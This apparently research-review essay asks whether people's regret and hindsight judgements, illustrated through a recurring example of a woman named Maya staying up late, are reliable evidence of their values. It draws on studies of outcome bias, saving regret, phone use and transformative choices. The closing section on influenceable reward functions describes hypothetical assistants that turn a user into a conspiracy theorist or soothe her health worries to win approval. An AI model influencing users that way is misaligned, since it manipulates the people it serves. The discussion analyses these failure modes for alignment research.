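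Even knowing exactly how impatient someone is isn't enough to infer their values from their behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym membership that costs 1, a workout that costs 16, and later benefits worth 30. The customer discounts costs and benefits one step away to a half of their value, and those two steps away to a third. Before the customer buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1. Once the customer has paid, it is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive customer buys the membership and never works out, a sophisticated one doesn't buy it, and a *resolute* one, who sticks to the original plan, buys it and works out.

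Skalse and Abate then prove that in nearly all environments of the kind they study, two equally impatient people can behave identically even though different choices would be best for them without that impatience. In the earlier model of Maya, staying up was worth +1 to her at midnight but −4 without present bias. If the videos instead brought a pleasure of 1.5 and a harm of 1, staying up would again be worth 1.5 − 0.5 = +1 at midnight, so she would do it just as often, but without present bias it would be worth +0.5. A system that knew exactly how impatient she is could therefore watch her for years and still not know whether she would be better off going to bed.

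Giving her phone away at 9 pm would separate these two cases, because she would do it only in the first. But the system then has to assume that giving the phone away is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a similar condition, due to van der Laan and colleagues. An observer can recover a reward exactly if it already knows a way of behaving that has an expected reward of zero in every situation.

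Researchers have made more progress where they already know what people want. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what drivers pay attention to. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a simple grid and recovered fairly accurately how inclined each was to overlook ice and traffic cones, though they did less well with parked cars. They also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes. Under a standard method that assumed full attention, a skid could only mean that the driver enjoyed ice, and the method reproduced the driving badly. So behaviour can be evidence against a theory of the planner if the possible rewards are limited enough. It is reasonable to assume that drivers don't want to crash, but what Maya wants is in dispute, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring wants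 and biases together to future work.

People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They show that what an observer can learn about this person's preferences depends on what the observer assumes about how the person learns. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can find out which option is best for the person, but not how much better it is. If the observer also assumes that the person picks each option in proportion to a particular function of its estimated value, and that these estimates become accurate, the observer can work out how much the person values each option relative to the others.

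Both assumptions fit how people choose films better than how they choose bedtimes, because both imply that people's habits end up close to what is best for them. If Maya were still watching until 1 am after a year, a system built on either assumption would conclude that she wanted to. The system would need a further assumption about whether she is learning or stuck.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can represent human values at all. Some values may not be comparable on a single scale, and people may construct their preferences as they go. If that is true of how Maya weighs sleep against her only free hours, there may be no single R to find, even with extra assumptions.

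### How much one regret should count

Regret can still be evidence, given the necessary assumptions. In a comment on *Learning human preferences*, Sammy Martin suggests combining what people do with what they approve of, because the two are biased in different ways. For instance, people seem to discount the future more in their actions than in their judgements. Comparing the two may show which part is bias. Regret could be compared with actions in the same way.

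Suppose an assistant starts with a probability of 0.4 that Maya's late night was *unendorsed*, meaning that on reflection she wouldn't stand by it. Suppose also that she voices regret after 60% of her unendorsed late nights and 20% of her endorsed ones. If she voices regret this morning, the probability becomes

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

If the assistant asks and she has no regrets, the same method gives 0.25. So her answer is quite informative either way.

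Suppose instead that Maya reproaches herself about nearly everything, and voices regret after 70% of unendorsed nights and 60% of endorsed ones. Her regret then raises the probability that a night was unendorsed only from 0.4 to 0.28 / 0.64, or about 0.44. Although she voices regret more often than before, each remark is weaker evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much the two rates differ. It would take about seven such remarks to reach the 0.67 that one gave in the first case. Even that assumes the remarks are independent of each other, which is unlikely for someone with a habit of complaining.

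The assistant can't get these rates from Maya's behaviour, even if it counts her remarks as behaviour. With the first set of numbers, she voices regret after 36% of her late nights. She would voice it equally often if 60% of those nights were unendorsed and she voiced regret after 20% of the unendorsed nights and 60% of the endorsed ones. Perhaps she was brought up to apologise for any time she takes for herself. In that case, her regret should *lower* the probability that the night was unendorsed, from 0.6 to 0.33. The two versions of Maya make the same remarks after the same nights, so a longer record wouldn't separate them. This is another example of the problem of the two minus signs, and a real person might fit it.

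To estimate the rates, developers need to know or assume, for some nights, whether Maya endorsed them. They could ask her on a calm afternoon which of a sample of past nights she stands by, then check how often she had voiced regret after those nights and after the others. This treats her afternoon answers as correct, which is a normative assumption, but one that Maya herself could inspect and reject.

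The work may be worth doing separately for each person and each kind of signal. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found, in simulations and a study with human participants, that systems learned people's goals better when researchers estimated the reliability of each type of feedback from data. Overestimating how rational people were could have "dire effects". An assistant that used the 60% and 20% rates for everyone would make a similar mistake with the self-reproacher. It would estimate a 0.67 probability that she didn't endorse her late night, when by her own rates the probability was below 0.5.

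## Does regret show a bad choice or a bad outcome?

Maya stays up until 1 am on Monday night and again on Tuesday night. On Tuesday morning her manager cancels a 9 am meeting, and she sleeps in. On Wednesday the meeting goes ahead, and she loses track of what she is saying in front of a client. She will probably regret the second late night more than the first, although she made the same choice both times and couldn't have known at midnight how either morning would go. The extra regret comes from luck, so it isn't evidence about whether she endorses staying up late. An assistant that learns from her regret needs to know how much she would have regretted staying up regardless of how the morning went.

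### Regretting a sound choice

In 1982 David Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed *regret theory*. It holds that people choosing under uncertainty compare what they might get with what they would have got from the option they turn down. They expect to feel regret if the rejected option would have turned out better and pleasure if it would have turned out worse, and they allow for both feelings when they choose.

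Suppose someone can have either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble pays $240 on average, so it is a sound choice for anyone who doesn't badly need the $200. One time in five it pays nothing, and the person wishes they had taken the $200. Compared with the certain $200, the gamble leaves them $100 ahead with probability 0.8 and $200 behind with probability 0.2. If being $200 behind matters twice as much to them as being $100 ahead, the gamble is better, at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it matters four times as much, the options tie, at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Anyone who minds large regrets more than that will take the $200 and earn $40 less on average.

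Regret also depends on what people find out. Someone who gambles and loses knows they gave up the $200, but someone who takes the $200 may never learn whether they would have won. If 100 people chose each option, about 20 of the gamblers would regret it and perhaps none of the others. An assistant that counted regrets would recommend the $200. If everyone learned how the gamble came out, about 80 of those who took the $200 would have something to regret, and the same count would favour the gamble. Similarly, Maya finds out every morning how tired she is, but after an early night she never finds out how much she would have enjoyed the videos.

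### Judging decisions by their results

Regret includes a judgement about a choice, and Baron and Hershey (1988) found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that people often can't judge a choice separately from its result. In one experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed, although they knew the odds and had been told to rate the thinking behind the decision.

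The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

Participants might have suspected that a doctor whose patient died had missed something. Another experiment made such a suspicion unlikely by using the gamble described above, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man who chose the gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated him 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

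Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the original students, most of them thought the outcome should count. Among the 44 who thought it shouldn't, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. The replication used only one medical story. In both studies people judged strangers, so we can only infer that they judge their own past choices the same way.

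It is sometimes reasonable to take outcomes into account. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, and that it can improve our estimate of the odds next time. Maya may learn from her bad Wednesday that she copes worse with little sleep than she had thought. But Baron and Hershey add that an outcome isn't evidence of what the decision-maker wanted, so we can't tell from the patient's death on the operating table how much he minded the pain.

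### Why people wish they had saved more

Many economists think people save too little for old age because they keep putting it off, and recommend remedies such as enrolling workers in pension plans by default. If they are right, many older people should wish they had saved more, and procrastinators should wish it most. In *Saving Regret*, Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2018) tested these predictions on about 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79.

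The researchers asked participants whether they would save more, less or about the same if they could redo their spending and saving since about age 45. When the question mentioned spending less, 60.9% said they would save more, compared with 66.6% when it didn't. The researchers then asked what people would have cut, and let those who couldn't have cut anything change their answer. After this, 58.5% of all participants still wished they had saved more, and under 2% wished they had saved less. In a follow-up survey, about two thirds of those who wished they had saved more said they felt this strongly or very strongly.

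Procrastinators, however, were hardly more likely to have regrets. Participants rated themselves on 12 questions about procrastination and related traits, such as how often they "put things off you should do but aren't really interested in". Their answers explained only 1.6% of the variation in regret. *Saving Regret and Procrastination* (Boersch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, reports that people with traits linked to procrastination had regrets about as often as people without them.

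Unexpected events, which economists call shocks, explained much more. Regret was most common among people who had been unemployed (77%) or had health problems that limited their work (79%). It was less common among people who had received an inheritance (46%) or whose investments had done better than expected (36%). Of people who reported only bad shocks, 73% had regrets, compared with 36% of those who reported only good ones.

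Börsch-Supan and colleagues describe three ways in which shocks could lead to regret. People may have judged the risks correctly, saved a sensible amount and been unlucky. They may have underestimated the risks. Or the risks may have grown after they made their plans. The survey can't separate these explanations, but none of them involves weakness of will. Even someone who underestimates a risk is mistaken about the facts and can still be acting on their values. An assistant that took a client's regret as a sign of weak will might lock away more of their pay, when they had needed better insurance against losing their job.

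The measure of procrastination may have been too crude to detect past lapses. It asked people in their sixties and seventies how they behave now, mostly on tasks in general, but the lapses would have involved money and might have happened decades earlier. The researchers rely on evidence that people who score higher than others on a personality trait in later life tend to keep doing so. The answers also didn't separate people well, since 77% said they put things off "some of the time".

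A weak measure of a cause can make its effect look small. Suppose lapses in saving explained 15% of the variation in regret, and people's answers about procrastination correlated with those lapses at only 0.3. If the answers were related to regret only through the lapses, they would explain 0.3² × 15%, or about 1.4% of the variation, which is close to the 1.6% that the researchers found.

The measure of shocks had an advantage, too, because participants reported only events that had made their finances turn out worse or better than expected. Their answers therefore already included the outcome. People short of money may also prefer to remember bad luck rather than bad habits.

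One survey item came closer to asking about a broken plan. About 15% of participants said they had saved less than they expected, and 82% of that group had regrets, a slightly higher share than among people who had experienced unemployment or illness. But the item doesn't distinguish between people who saved less because of holidays and those who saved less because of hospital bills.

A comparison with Singapore relies less on people's descriptions of themselves. Workers and employers there must together contribute about 37% of earnings to funds for retirement, housing and health care, so people have much less room to put off saving. Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan (2026), in *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore*, found that about half of people aged 60 to 74 in the two countries regretted not having saved more. Regret was more common in the United States,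 which they attribute to Americans' greater exposure to shocks. Procrastination again explained little or nothing.

*Saving Regret*, by Börsch-Supan, Hurd and Rohwedder (2024), summarizes an earlier version and reports figures of 54% for the United States and 46% for Singapore. Among people who reported none of the 11 shocks in the survey, regret was almost equally common in both countries. If putting off saving caused most of the regret, we would expect Singaporeans without shocks to have much less of it than similar Americans. The similar rates are therefore fairly good evidence against procrastination as the main cause, though the countries also differ in economic growth and in the cost of health care and college. The similarity may also mean that many older people wish they had more money, however they behaved.

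### Regret after a few minutes on the phone

Retirement savers look back over decades, in which much can happen to them. People who have just closed Instagram can say at once whether they regret opening it, when luck has had little time to affect the outcome. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates at one university, for a week. After social media sessions, a phone app asked them to rate their regret from 1 to 7 and say whether they had spent more or less time than they had intended. The study covered 1,445 sessions, half of them under 90 seconds.

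The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. With both in one model, the coefficients were 0.72 for the gap and 0.18 for length. So people seem to regret overrunning their intentions more than spending time. This fits four earlier experiments in which Seta, Seta and colleagues found that decisions were less regrettable when they matched the decision-maker's goals, mood or personality.

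But participants reported what they had intended only after the session, in the same short survey as their regret. Someone annoyed at having spent 40 minutes on Instagram may remember having meant to take only a quick look. Annoyance could therefore affect both the regret and the gap that participants reported, but not the session length, which the phone recorded. The comparison between shocks and procrastination is uneven in much the same way. In both studies, the better predictor was people's own judgment of how far things had departed from what they expected or intended.

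The researchers also interviewed 16 of the participants. One recalled staying on too long and said, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it," which sounds like akrasia. Another opened the phone to relax before sleep and found that two hours had gone by. That person had lost track of time, and a visible clock might have helped. Others went on social media to avoid a task and said they regretted it from the start.

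An assistant would have to predict regret to step in before a session. The researchers trained a program on phone and smartwatch data to pick out the sessions each person would regret more than usual. After training on a person's other sessions, it ranked a more regretted session above a less regretted one 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. With phone data alone, it scored 73%. For people it had no data on, it scored only about 55%. It reached 70%, the researchers' threshold for being useful, for 5 of the 19 participants with usable smartwatch data.

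Even these results may be too optimistic. The researchers split each person's sessions at random into training and test sets, so sessions from the same day could end up in both. The most useful predictor was the previous day's screen time, which is the same for every session on a given day. The program may therefore have partly learned which days of that week were bad, which would not help it the week after.

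### When regret points to a lapse

Regret is good evidence of a lapse if the person knowingly went against an earlier intention and could have foreseen the result they now regret. Maya's late nights usually fit this. She decides at 9 pm to stop at 11, sees the clock pass midnight, and knows from experience how she will feel at breakfast.

Other regrets lack at least one of these features. A 70-year-old who never planned to save more didn't break a plan, and may be judging the past by a standard they adopted later. The person who lost two hours before sleep may have had an intention but didn't notice breaking it. People who lose their jobs may have kept to a sensible savings plan and then suffered a shock they couldn't have predicted. Many smokers who wish they had never started couldn't have known as teenagers how hard it would be to stop.

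Maya's memory isn't a reliable guide to whether a particular night fits. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand. After a bad meeting, Maya may feel that she knew all along it would go badly. An assistant would do better to ask her at 9 pm what time she means to stop, and to check whether the meeting was already in her calendar.

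Her regrets after lucky mornings are especially informative. If her manager cancels the meeting and she still wishes she had gone to bed at 11, a bad meeting can't be the reason. If she regrets late nights only when the next day goes wrong, her regret is much weaker evidence that she doesn't endorse them. Even a clear lapse shows only that she broke an intention, which may have been a poor one, as Huck's was.

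A better study would record people's intentions in advance and vary their luck. Each evening, participants could say when they mean to stop using their phones. During late sessions, they could answer a brief question about whether they think they should still be on their phones. In the morning, a lottery would decide who had to start a paid task at 8 am and who could sleep until 10, and everyone would then rate their regret about the night before. Any reliable difference in regret between the early and late starters would be due to luck. For mornings with the same starting time, the researchers could compare each person's regret after nights when they kept their intention and nights when they broke it. If people regretted broken intentions more even when they could sleep until 10, their regret would be responding to something about the choice.

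A similar study of saving would take decades, but researchers have begun part of the work. According to *Saving Regret*, a page from the Munich Center for the Economics of Aging, they have also asked about saving regret in SHARE, a survey of older people in 17 EU countries, Switzerland and Israel. SHARE interviews the same people repeatedly, so researchers could check some of the shocks people remember against what they reported at the time. They would still need to ask people in their forties how much they intend to save, and interview them again in their sixties. If people who broke their plans without suffering any shock had no more regrets about saving than people who kept to theirs, such regret would be poor evidence of weakness of will.

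## Which later moment should count?

Maya may give a different answer about last night when asked at breakfast, that evening and a year later, even if luck had nothing to do with how her morning went. White trusts regret more when it comes after the act, and anyone who collects hindsight feedback relies on the same idea. But "after the act" can mean the next morning or forty years later, and people tend to regret different things as time passes.

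### A false alarm at breakfast

In the earlier model of Maya's late nights, staying up costs her 10 the next day, so a series finale that gives her a pleasure of 12 is worth it. That model assumed that she weighs the pleasure and the tiredness equally when she looks back. At breakfast, though, the finale is over and she is still tired. Suppose she gives half weight to anything that isn't happening now, whether it is past or still to come. Her verdict on the finale then changes during the day:

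- At breakfast, she discounts only the pleasure: 0.5 × 12 − 10 = −4.
- By evening, once the tiredness has passed, she discounts both: 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = +1.

Her regret at breakfast is a false alarm that goes away by itself. If the videos had been worth only 6, she would still regret the late night when evening came, at 3 − 5 = −2. An assistant could therefore tell the two nights apart by asking her in the evening, but not at breakfast, when she regrets both. If she felt only tiredness at breakfast, every late night would come out at −10, and the assistant could learn nothing from her complaint about how much she had enjoyed the videos.

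Waiting even longer could cause the opposite mistake. The evening is a good time to ask because the pleasure and the tiredness have faded equally. Suppose a year later Maya still gives the pleasure a weight of one half, but gives the tiredness only one fifth. The night whose pleasure was worth 6 now comes out at 3 − 2 = +1, so she remembers it fondly even though it did her more harm than good.

### Guilt that fades and pleasures missed

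There is some evidence that such memories do fade unevenly. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz argue that people at first regret having indulged themselves but later regret having denied themselves. They use *hyperopia*, or long-sightedness, to mean putting work, saving and duty first too often.

They asked 31 people waiting for flights and 32 visitors to a city park to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned each person to recall a choice from either the previous week or at least five years earlier, and to recall choosing either work or pleasure. Everyone rated their current regret from 1 to 7. People who had chosen work also rated how much they felt they had missed out, and people who had chosen pleasure rated their guilt.

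| Average rating | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret about choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Regret about choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Sense of missing out after choosing work | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Guilt after choosing pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |

For last week's choices, people regretted work and pleasure about equally. For the old ones, they regretted work much more.

The researchers found a clearer reversal among 69 students, whom they recruited a week after the winter break and asked about either that break or the previous year's. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated three regrets about enjoying themselves too little, such as "I should have traveled more", and three about working too little, such as "I should have studied more". Students asked about the recent break rated the regrets about work 0.5 points higher on average, while those asked about the previous year's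 break rated the regrets about enjoyment 0.7 points higher.

Another 24 people, all alumni who had graduated from the same university 40 years earlier, answered the same questions at a reunion and scored +0.9. The researchers also asked everyone whether they regretted having too little self-control or too much, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher numbers meant too much. The averages were 3.6 for last week's break, 4.2 for last year's and 5.2 for the alumni.

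The four groups of travellers and park visitors had only about 16 people each. People also chose which occasion to recall, so the older choices may have been more regrettable from the start. Someone who still remembers working one evening five years ago may remember it because they missed a wedding, while an example from last week may be an ordinary evening. The alumni are a selected group too, because students who failed their exams after enjoying their winter breaks too much would not have graduated.

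Keinan and Kivetz repeated the work-or-pleasure comparison with about 80 students. Average regret about choosing work was 1.4 for last week and 2.5 for five years ago. Average regret about choosing pleasure was 2.8 for last week and 2.2 for five years ago, a difference too small to be reliable in a sample of this size. The pattern recurred in part, but the same researchers ran the study and again let people choose their own examples.

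The studies also support different explanations for the reversal. In the journal version, also titled *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) conclude that distance in time weakens guilt and strengthens the sense of missing out. Both changes appear among the travellers and park visitors. But in another of the working paper's experiments, fading guilt was enough to produce the reversal. The 124 students in that experiment read about two friends, one who ordered chocolate cake and one who ordered fruit salad. When the meal was five years ago rather than yesterday, students thought the cake eater would feel much less guilt (1.8 against 3.8), but the fruit eater would feel just as much sense of missing out (3.7 both times).

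This matters because guilt may fade simply because people forget the downsides of a pleasure, as Maya does a year later in the example above. Keinan and Kivetz offer a different explanation. They regard the distant view as the broader one, from which people can see how many pleasures they have turned down. Ratings of guilt can't show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether the downsides persisted. If the students who stopped regretting their idle break had also made up the work, their later judgment would be more convincing than if their grades had suffered and they no longer thought about why.

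Keinan and Kivetz expect regret about indulgence to fade, except after *lapses*, in which people know which option is better but give in to something that has little appeal at other times. One of their examples, which is close to Maya's, is a person who finds it hard to turn off the television at night but doesn't feel deprived after doing so. They contrast lapses with *dilemmas*, in which the pleasure is valuable and the right choice is unclear.

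Maya's ordinary late nights look like lapses if she would hardly miss the videos, but more like dilemmas if those two hours are her only time to herself. Her older regrets could help show which they are. If she still wishes in December that she had gone to bed earlier in March, her regret has outlasted the tiredness. If instead she mainly wishes she had kept more evenings for herself, the resolution may have been too strict.

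### What people didn't do, and what they expect to regret

Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec described a related pattern in 1995. People regret mistaken actions more in the short term, but regret things they failed to do more in the long term. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) replicated this, though Gilovich took part in both studies.

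Keinan and Kivetz designed their studies to rule out the possibility that guilt about pleasure fades because people come to regret inaction more over time. That could explain the fading if going to a party counts as action and staying in to work counts as inaction. But eating cake and eating fruit are both actions, and all six statements about the winter break concern things the students had not done. If people simply came to regret inaction more, the students should have regretted both the missed travel and the missed studying more after a year. Instead, they regretted the missed travel more and the missed studying less.

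Both patterns are a problem for an assistant that asks about the events in its log. Maya's app can ask whether she regrets the videos she watched, but it has no record of the choir she didn't join or the friend she didn't call. In twenty years, those may be her biggest regrets, and they may have as much to do with her early nights as with her late ones.

An assistant could ask people to predict their distant regret instead of waiting for it, but the question can change what they choose. In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) offered 122 students a choice of prizes in a real lottery, either a $30 voucher for a drugstore chain or a year's subscription to a nightlife magazine. Some students first had to predict which choice they would regret more. Of those asked about their regret ten years later, 68% then chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those asked about the next day. The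 figure was 38% when the question gave no particular time and 40% among students who weren't asked about regret. Each group had only about 30 students, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the time named in the question seems to have affected many of their decisions.

People's predictions of regret can also be wrong. In 2004 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues compared the regret people expected with what they felt. Students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after narrowly losing a contest than after clearly losing it, and subway riders made the same mistake about narrowly missing a train. The researchers suggested that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. If so, people may give up something valuable to avoid a regret they would hardly have felt, and an assistant that acted on their predictions would help them make that mistake.

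These findings give some support to White's doubts about expected regret. People may overestimate how much regret they will feel, and their estimate depends on which future moment they have in mind.

### A choice can change the person who judges it

So far Maya has wanted the same things throughout, and only her weights and memories have changed. Some choices also change what a person wants, so they have partly shaped the person who later looks back on them.

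In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) considers whether to spend an evening working on a paper or go to a film. She expects that if she works, she will be glad the next day that she did, so she concludes that she should work. This seems sensible. But a 14-year-old could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should have a baby now, because if she does, she will love the child and be glad that she had it. Harman thinks this is plainly bad reasoning, although the girl's prediction is correct.

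Harman argues that the mother's later gladness can be reasonable, and that it need not mean love has distorted her view. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that has this child in it. Her preference is not based on false information or poor judgement, so better information would not correct it.

Harman instead rejects a principle that seems to support both arguments. According to this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be at least as well informed and as good a judge, she should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. People try to believe what is true, and the truth about a given matter stays the same, so they can treat their better-informed future selves as experts. But people can reasonably prefer things partly because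 of whom they love, and whom they love changes. The 14-year-old has no child to love yet, so she does not yet have the mother's reason.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would probably have a different child later and love that one. The same reasoning would support both having a baby now and waiting. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't solve the problem, because a worse choice can produce stronger gladness. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can only just manage. If Mary has a fifth, the whole family will be worse off, but she will love the child and find it unbearable to imagine life without it. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been prudent.

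Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually a good reason. For example, she will be glad she worked on the paper because working on it was better. The reasoning fails if she can see that her gladness would come from something else, such as bad evidence, attachment to a particular person, or being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become. She applies this to someone who joins the army reserves, becomes tougher and more respectful of authority, and learns to value being that way. The recruit's later approval is a poor reason to enlist, because the army would have produced the approval along with the toughness.

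This diagnosis is convincing, but it is hard for an assistant to use. To tell whether someone is glad because they chose well or only because they changed, the assistant already needs some idea of which choice was better, and the gladness was supposed to be evidence of that.

In Harman's most disputed example, parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby can expect to love the deaf adult he becomes and to be glad of their decision. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because deafness limits a person's life in ways that the benefits of being deaf don't outweigh. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, sees no sufficient reason to believe that the child's life would go better with the implant. Both agree that the parents' future gladness doesn't settle the matter, but they disagree about what would.

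### Asking the other possible selves

Howard discusses people who decide for someone else, which is closer to an assistant's position. She starts with a supposedly true story about an old clown of the Fratellini family, who thanked his father on French television for breaking his legs as a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it does not excuse him.

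John Rawls had a similar worry about a psychiatrist whose forced treatment changes a patient's philosophical beliefs. The patient may later approve of the beliefs and the treatment, but Rawls thought this irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist was justified. Howard thinks Rawls went too far. Parents make a child take piano lessons, and the child is later glad of them because they led her to love music. Every value has a cause, and people can have good reasons for values that someone else helped to give them.

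Her alternative is to consider the child's attitudes in all the relevant futures, not only the one the parent prefers. The clown whose father broke his legs is grateful, but he would hardly wish for broken legs if his father had left them alone. The comparison is less one-sided for piano lessons, since many adults who never had lessons wish they had. When an assistant plans to change someone's habits, it is useful to check both whether the person would approve if the plan worked and whether they would wish for the change if nobody had tried it.

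The check won't always give an answer. In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argues that people who love their child or their life's work can't wholeheartedly regret what they did to make it possible, even if they should never have done it. For Wallace, the young mother's decision remains unjustified after she has lost the ability to regret it. He extends the point to people whose lives and attachments depend on unfair social arrangements. By affirming their lives, they come close to affirming those arrangements too. If Wallace is right, a person may be unable to regret something and still be correct in thinking it was wrong. An assistant that asked only "Do you regret it?" would miss that judgement, so it would do better to also ask "Should you have done it?"

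L. A. Paul raises a difficulty that people face before they choose. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that all your friends have become vampires and tell you that they love it and would never go back. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and becoming one would also change what you care about. Your friends already have a vampire's tastes when they tell you how much they love it. Paul thinks that real decisions such as whether to have a first child are similar, and that people can't make them by imagining how each future would feel. She suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Howard is more hopeful that people can learn from those who have already had an experience, at least about what they are likely to prefer afterwards.

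Lack of regret is often weak evidence that a choice was right. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a person made a life-changing choice badly. Suppose also that most people adapt to whatever they chose, so that only 10% of those who chose badly have regrets, and 2% of those who chose well. The probability of a bad choice then falls only to 38% if the person has no regrets, but rises to about 77% (0.04 / 0.052) if they do.

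When a choice tends to make people approve of it afterwards, regret is more informative than approval. Smoking is a partial example, because it gives people a strong desire to smoke, yet about nine in ten smokers in the telephone survey wished they had never started. But Harman leaves open whether an experience can also lead someone to reasonably regret a choice that was right. If it can, regret after a transformative choice might also mislead.

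### Which self should an AI system serve?

AI researchers face the same problem when they define what a system should maximise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of an AI system's decisions, in which a fixed reward function scores everything that happens. In the extended model, the scores depend on the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. Designers then have to choose which of the person's states of mind to use for scoring.

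In one of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores it +100. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories for three days:

- Scored throughout by Bob as he was at the start, the three days are worth −300.
- Scored each day by Bob as he is that day, they are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.
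- Scored throughout by Bob as he is at the end, they are worth +300.

A system that learns from later regret uses the last of these methods. It has as much reason to turn Bob into someone who stands by whatever happened as to help him make choices he will stand by. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence. They also describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that tries to maximise her final satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by helping her eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied and have no regrets, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

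Using only the original preferences protects Bob here, but it wouldn't if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted. The system would then keep him one, and draw him back in if he began to have doubts. This method can also change a person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

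Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a fault in each:

| Whose view decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment, about that moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end, about everything | Any influence is acceptable if it wins the person's approval |
| The person at the start, about everything | The system blocks later changes of mind, or leads people into lives they come to hate |
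| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people develop better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| The person now, about the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan ahead |
| One state of mind that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
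| Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must prefer the system's help to its doing nothing | Often the only thing the system may do is nothing |

The last rule is their own proposal, and it is similar to Howard's comparison of possible futures. It would forbid the Fratellini father's plan, because a son with sound legs would object. But it would also forbid much useful help, because it gives a veto to anyone a person might become, including the Bob who believes in conspiracies. Alice's request to be refused unhealthy food would fail if any Alice she might become would rather have the food.

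In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the final self an important role but limit how the system may bring that self about. They require *reflective endorsement*, which means that at the end of some period, the person's dissatisfaction with what happened must be below a set level. A person is dissatisfied if they prefer some change that would have been readily available. They also require *bounded influence*, which limits how far the system may push the person's preferences, in total and at any one step, from how they would have developed under a baseline such as minimal intervention. The system also may not increase people's factual errors, so it could not soothe Alice by misleading her about her health.

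These limits address the most obvious fault of relying on the final self, but the designers still have to decide when the period ends. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on this choice and that designers could use a range of times instead. The winter-break studies suggest that a system planning students' holidays would have assigned more studying if it went by their views a week later, and more travel if it went by their views a year later. To average over a range of times, designers would have to decide how much each time counts.

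The limit on influence also applies to good and bad changes alike. Taken strictly, it could stop an assistant from encouraging a 14-year-old to have a baby, because the baby would greatly change what she cares about, but it could also stop the assistant from encouraging a couple in their thirties who have wanted a child for years. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of not intervening is wrong for some cases, such as addiction, where the person's preferences may already be developing badly. Their framework leaves designers to decide which changes are improvements.

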